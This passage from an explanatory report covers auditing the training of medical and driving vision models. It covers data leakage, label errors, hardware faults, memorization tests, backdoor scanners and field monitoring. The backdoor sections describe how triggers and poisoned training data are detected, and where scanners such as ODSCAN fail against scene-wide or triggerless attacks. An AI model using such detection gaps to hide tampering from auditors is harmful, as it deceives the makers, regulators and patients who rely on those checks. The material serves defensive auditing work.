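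| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten segments, plus a reference run | A small convolutional network and an autoencoder | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | The verifier |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of updates, on the trainer's machine | None | Up to 1.19 times the training time | Nobody, if the checking program resists tampering |
| Jia and colleagues | Random sub-runs, at several providers | Image networks with five kinds of backdoor | Depends on how many sub-runs and providers | Some providers, with no collusion |

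The overheads come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of which method has the lowest overhead. Four of the six methods have results on vision models, but none on a deployed driving or medical system.

The vision tests by Srivastava, Su and Nguyen and their colleagues used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and a rounding log for a detector's much larger images would take far more storage. Detector training code also tends to crop, flip and blend images at random, and a verifier has to reproduce each of those choices. These obstacles look manageable for a network as small as SMIRK's, and repeating the whole run exactly on the same type of GPU would avoid the weaknesses of both sampling and tolerances. A supplier could check fairly cheaply whether the weights match by training its detector twice before promising a carmaker that they will.

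## Finding a training failure from the data, the model and its use

An assessor cannot repeat a training run if the supplier has discarded the random seed or no longer has the GPUs. The assessor then has only indirect evidence: the dataset, the logs and checkpoints, the finished network, and its record on the road or in the clinic.

Fingerprints and label counts reveal changed files, but problems that were in the dataset from the start need other methods.

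### Overlap between training and test images

Auditors look for near-duplicates of test images in the training set by comparing the images themselves. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels and correlated every test image with every training image. They counted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98 as duplicates. In a widely used collection of brain scans, 460 of 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. The same check found none among 624 chest X-rays that served as a control. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) used nearly the same criterion and found near-duplicates for 20 of 78 breast ultrasound test images, but for only one of 681 colonoscopy images.

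A more common tool, the *perceptual hash*, turns an image's appearance into a short code. Vangala and colleagues tested one at a common setting, and it wrongly flagged 93% of the clean chest X-rays, because scans of the same body part in the same pose look alike. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a leakage check for driving images that also uses a perceptual hash. A team that relies on such a check should first test it on images known to be unrelated.

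Image comparison can't reliably detect that two different slices came from the same patient. The brain-scan collection has no patient identifiers, but Vangala and colleagues recovered some by matching images to an earlier release that had them. They could trace only 201 test images, and 192 of those came from patients who also had images in the training set.

When Vangala and colleagues removed the duplicates from the test set, average accuracy across nine network designs rose by 0.9 points. This does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that near-copies inflate accuracy but kept the test images fixed. Removing test images also changes how hard the test is, and Vangala and colleagues could not establish whether the duplicates were easier or harder than the rest. A stable score after removing duplicates is therefore weak evidence that the leak was harmless.

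They also trained a simple model on properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, with no access to the anatomy. It separated tumour from no tumour with 95.9% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), compared with 98.9% for the best network. The tumour-free images came from a different source, which a network may be able to recognise from traces in the pixels. A duplicate check would not reveal this problem. In part of a public mammography collection, *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) found that the order of the identifiers alone predicted the label almost perfectly. Checking whether such metadata predicts the label takes minutes and is worth doing before any training.

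Training and test sets can share places in driving data, just as they can share patients in medical data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard benchmark for systems that plan a car's path lay within four metres of a training scene. They divided the cities into separate training and test areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each system once on the original division and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three systems that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when trained on the separated areas, and one with no sensors scored 1.5 points lower. One system had apparently memorised places, because its gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7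 points elsewhere. A pedestrian detector may gain less from memorising a street, but checking for overlap requires only the car's recorded positions.

Inherited weights may also have been trained on test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites a check that found overlaps of up to 21.5% between standard test sets and the web images used to train the CLIP model.

### Finding suspect labels

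*Confident learning*, a popular method, flags an image when a trained network confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, propose using the network's internal features instead, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. Their method, ALED, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under the recorded one. Chaudhry and colleagues tested both methods by deliberately changing 5% of the labels.

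*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a separate network to find missing, false and misclassified objects by showing it many examples of damaged labels. The results depend heavily on the images and on whether the errors are real:

| Images | Errors | Method | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Planted | Confident learning | 42.3% | 94.2% |
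| Chest X-rays | Planted | ALED | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Breast images (546 for training) | Planted | ALED | 7.4% | 28.6% |
| Street scenes | Planted | Trained error detector | 95.8% | 40.2% |
| Street scenes | Real | Trained error detector | 70.4% of those known | 6.6% |

In the last row, a reviewer must check about 15 suggestions to find one real error. Even the 70.4% is probably too high, because the known errors came from reviewing suggestions from this method and one other. Confident learning also does worse on real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a human review of 40,000 scanned documents and reports that confident learning, at its default settings, found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

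All these methods look for labels that don't fit a pattern in the rest of the data. If a script drops every nodule that touches the chest wall, the pattern itself is wrong, and the predictions of a network trained on those labels will match them. To find such an error, someone has to compare a sample of the labels with the radiologists' original marks.

### Watching the run for hardware faults

Most training programs can log the loss and the overall size of the gradient at every update. A faulty chip that flips a high-order bit can make one number enormous, which makes the gradient jump. An unusual batch can also cause a jump, so to find the cause, an engineer can reload the last checkpoint and run the same batches on a different machine. If the jump returns, the data or the software is the more likely cause, and if it disappears, the first machine is suspect.

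A log without jumps proves little, as Ma and colleagues' faulty machines showed. Finding small errors requires checking the arithmetic directly, which engineers can do with a checksum. Suppose a chip multiplies two tables of numbers:

| First table | Second table | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The columns of the first table add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this short row by the second table gives 62 and 72, which are also the column sums of the product. If the chip returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 and the check fails. For large tables, the check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. The check needs a tolerance for rounding, so it misses errors smaller than that tolerance.

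When several GPUs train one network together, comparing fingerprints of their copies of the weights would expose a bug like BLOOM's. It would miss a GPU that computes its share of the gradient wrongly, because the program averages the shares and sends the same wrong average to every GPU.

Repeating an update on a second machine of the same type can catch that error. If a defective GPU corrupts one update in 1,000 and the team repeats a random 1% of SMIRK's 140,000 updates, the chance of catching at least one error is about 75%. Repeating the update on the same GPU is less reliable, since some defective chips produce the same error every time.

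### Testing what the network remembers

If the supplier saved checkpoints, a verifier can test whether the network learned from the data the supplier declared. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a network temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on. They define

memorization of an example = average loss on unused examples − loss on that example

and measure how much it rises from one checkpoint to the next. They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. Memorization of each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it, and the pattern was visible from only 1% of the data. Checkpoints that a trainer had invented by blending two real ones did not show the pattern.

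The test also gives an upper limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. The limit is based on the value below which 10% of the rises for the unused examples fall. If the trainer had skipped all the declared examples, about 10% of their rises would fall below that value too. If only 2% do, the trainer skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of the declared examples. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit distinguished stretches of training that were reported honestly from those in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the declared data.

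Undeclared additions are much harder to find, because the verifier doesn't have the extra examples to test. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text from the same source to one stretch of training, or 5% from a different source, and the memorization test showed no difference. The weights moved unusually far during that stretch, so a verifier would know where to look. But they concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape both checks, and that their method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. Liu and Sharma's main criticism is that a network can memorize every declared example as expected and still have been trained on undeclared poisoned data.

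The method may also work less well on image networks. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and warn that models trained for many epochs on less data may need a different test. SMIRK's network was trained on every image ten times. With one checkpoint per epoch, every image would be used between each checkpoint and the next, so the test could not check the order of the images.

### Scanning the finished network for backdoors

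Backdoor scanners need only the finished model and sometimes a few clean images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year research programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and describes two main families of scanner.

*Trigger inversion* searches for the trigger. For each class, the scanner looks for a small patch that makes the network give that answer whatever the image shows:

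altered image = (1 − mask) × original image + mask × pattern

The scanner adjusts the mask and the pattern so that the attack succeeds with as small a mask as possible. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the scanner reports a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this the more powerful family of methods, but it requires much more computation.

*Weight analysis* looks for unusual numbers in the model file. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class:

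score for class i = wᵢ · features + bᵢ

A backdoor has to raise the target class's score whenever the trigger appears, which often leaves wᵢ or bᵢ looking different from those of the other classes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, built a scanner, DFBScanner, that combines several statistics of these numbers. They compared it with older methods on networks that classify traffic signs, 720 with backdoors and 78 without:

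| Scanner | What it examines | Backdoors found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | Last-layer weights | 99.0% | 0% |
| DQ | Average last-layer weight | 75.7% | 9.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | Possible triggers | 54.2% | 12.8% |
| BARBIE | Responses to artificial inputs | 86.7% | 61.5% |

Yu and colleagues suspect that BARBIE flags so many clean networks because those trained with different seeds vary more than it allows for. Their own scanner has a similar weakness, because they set its thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, and few manufacturers have a collection like that for their own design. When they instead compared a group of networks with each other, without a reference set, the scanner still found nearly all the backdoored ones. This comparison assumes that most of the group is clean, so if a team trained all its candidates on one poisoned dataset,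 none would stand out.

When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Across its small test set, DFBScanner found 97.2% of backdoors and flagged 0.95% of clean networks. If one supplied network in 1,000 has a backdoor, a thousand scans would produce about ten alarms, about nine of them false. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate the training run, but not enough evidence to accuse a supplier.

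Pedestrian detectors are harder to scan for backdoors than classifiers, because a detector produces many boxes and the trigger may affect any of them. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from the IARPA programme, tries patches near objects and narrows its search to the boxes that respond. Reese and colleagues report that it averaged 94% accuracy on 594 detectors, about half of them with backdoors. But *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect a whole scene, and its accuracy fell to 50% in every setting. The paper's own method, which examines the boxes before the detector discards overlapping ones, averaged 96.3% in two of the settings, though a new kind of attack could well defeat it too.

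High accuracy can also come from the mix of models in a test. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) classified 47 of 50 image-and-text models correctly, but 40 had backdoors, so calling every model backdoored would have been right about 40 of them.

Some alarms reveal a real weakness that nobody planted, such as a network's reliance on snow to recognise bears. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish these weaknesses from planted backdoors, because patches can succeed more than half the time on detectors trained without tampering, while the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from real backdoors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Scanners can also miss tampering that uses no trigger, such as Su and colleagues' attack on ten chosen images.

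### Comparing a new version with the old one

When a maker retrains a network, it can run both versions on the same test cases and list every case on which they differ. The figures below are invented for the lung-nodule detector:

| Nodules | Number | Old version found | New version found | Found only by old | Found only by new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the chest wall | 60 | 54 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
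| Elsewhere | 540 | 486 | 504 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 600 | 540 | 540 | 26 | 26 |

Both versions find 90% of the nodules overall, but the new version finds only 60% of those next to the chest wall. In that area, the old version alone finds 20 nodules and the new version alone finds 2. If each version were equally likely to find a nodule that the other misses, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tests, so bad luck does not explain the low rate. The result would stand out even if the maker had examined fifty subgroups.

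Some changes are normal, since even a new random seed changes some of a model's answers. A maker can find out how many to expect by training the old specification twice and comparing the results. A cluster of new errors in one subgroup suggests a fault. In medical imaging, the subgroups to check include those the FDA draft lists for validation, such as clinical site, scanner, disease variables, age and sex. Vehicle makers could group errors by distance, lighting, weather and type of road user.

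The comparison also works on images without labels. The maker can run both versions on a month of new scans and ask radiologists to read only the ones where the versions disagree. This doesn't find errors that both versions make.

### Tracing missed nodules to their cause

Once a network is in use, the maker can watch for changes in error rates, user corrections and incident reports, but each of these leaves out many failures. A radiologist who deletes a false mark creates a record at once, but a nodule that both the detector and the radiologist miss may go unnoticed until the patient's next scan. When a driver brakes early for a pedestrian, no one can see whether the car would have braked. The maker can recover some of this evidence by saving the images from just before the driver braked and checking whether the detector had found the pedestrian. The FDA draft warns that users may be less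 likely to notice a decline in performance when a device works with little human involvement, or when a different clinician sees the patient later.

Suppose a retrained nodule detector normally misses 10% of the nodules that radiologists find. At one hospital, it misses 40 of the first 200 from a particular scanner. Chance would produce about 20 misses, give or take four, so something has probably changed. The scanner may be faulty, the patients may be different, or the training may have gone wrong. Four checks help to separate these causes:

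| Check | Training failure | Changed population | Faulty scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a test object with known contents | Normal image | Normal image | Often a distorted or noisy image |
| Run the previous version on the same scans | Finds many of the missed nodules | Probably misses them too | Probably misses them too |
| Run the new version on older scans from this scanner | Misses too many | Usual error rate | Usual error rate |
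| Compare the training files with the specification | They differ | They match | They match |

The first three checks need stored scans, the scanner's service records and a copy of the previous version. The maker should also confirm that the hospital's model file has the right fingerprint, and compare the size and position of the nodules with those in the test set. If the patients now have smaller nodules but the detector finds each size as often as before, the change in patients explains the rise.

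Only the last check can distinguish a training failure from a poor specification, because a badly chosen dataset would give the same results in the other three. It requires the labels that the training program read. Suppose this make of scanner stores its slices in reverse order, so a conversion script put the radiologists' marks at the wrong end of each scan. The network would then have learned to treat real nodules from these scanners as background. Drawing the marks over the scans would reveal the error, but counting them would not, because none are missing. The problem could have gone unnoticed in the release test if few test scans came from this make. To confirm the cause, the maker would correct the marks, retrain with several seeds, and check whether the extra misses disappear.

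### Whether field monitoring is enough

A manufacturer might reply that it can skip most checks of training and monitor the product in use instead. Field monitoring covers conditions that no test plan included, and it can reveal a dangerous network whatever made it dangerous. The FDA draft acknowledges that testing before release may not control every risk, because patients, equipment and users change. An audit of the training run could not anticipate all of these changes either.

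But monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected people. Suppose the faulty detector above examines 50 nodules a month and misses 20% instead of 10%. If the maker investigates when misses rise three standard deviations above normal, it has about an even chance of an alarm after 81 nodules, or about seven weeks. By then the detector will have missed eight more nodules than it should. If misses can be reliably confirmed only by a follow-up scan a year later, the detector will have examined about 680 nodules by the time of the alarm and missed 68 more than it should. Radiologists will catch some of these, but a hundred hospitals with the same fault would have thousands of extra misses.

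For a pedestrian detector, the evidence of a training failure may be a collision. Faults that affect few people are also slow to show up in error rates, and those people bear all the harm from the delay. Drawing a sample of the converted marks over the scans before training would have taken an afternoon. A maker needs field monitoring to catch changes after release, but it is a slow and dangerous way to find an error that was already in the training files.
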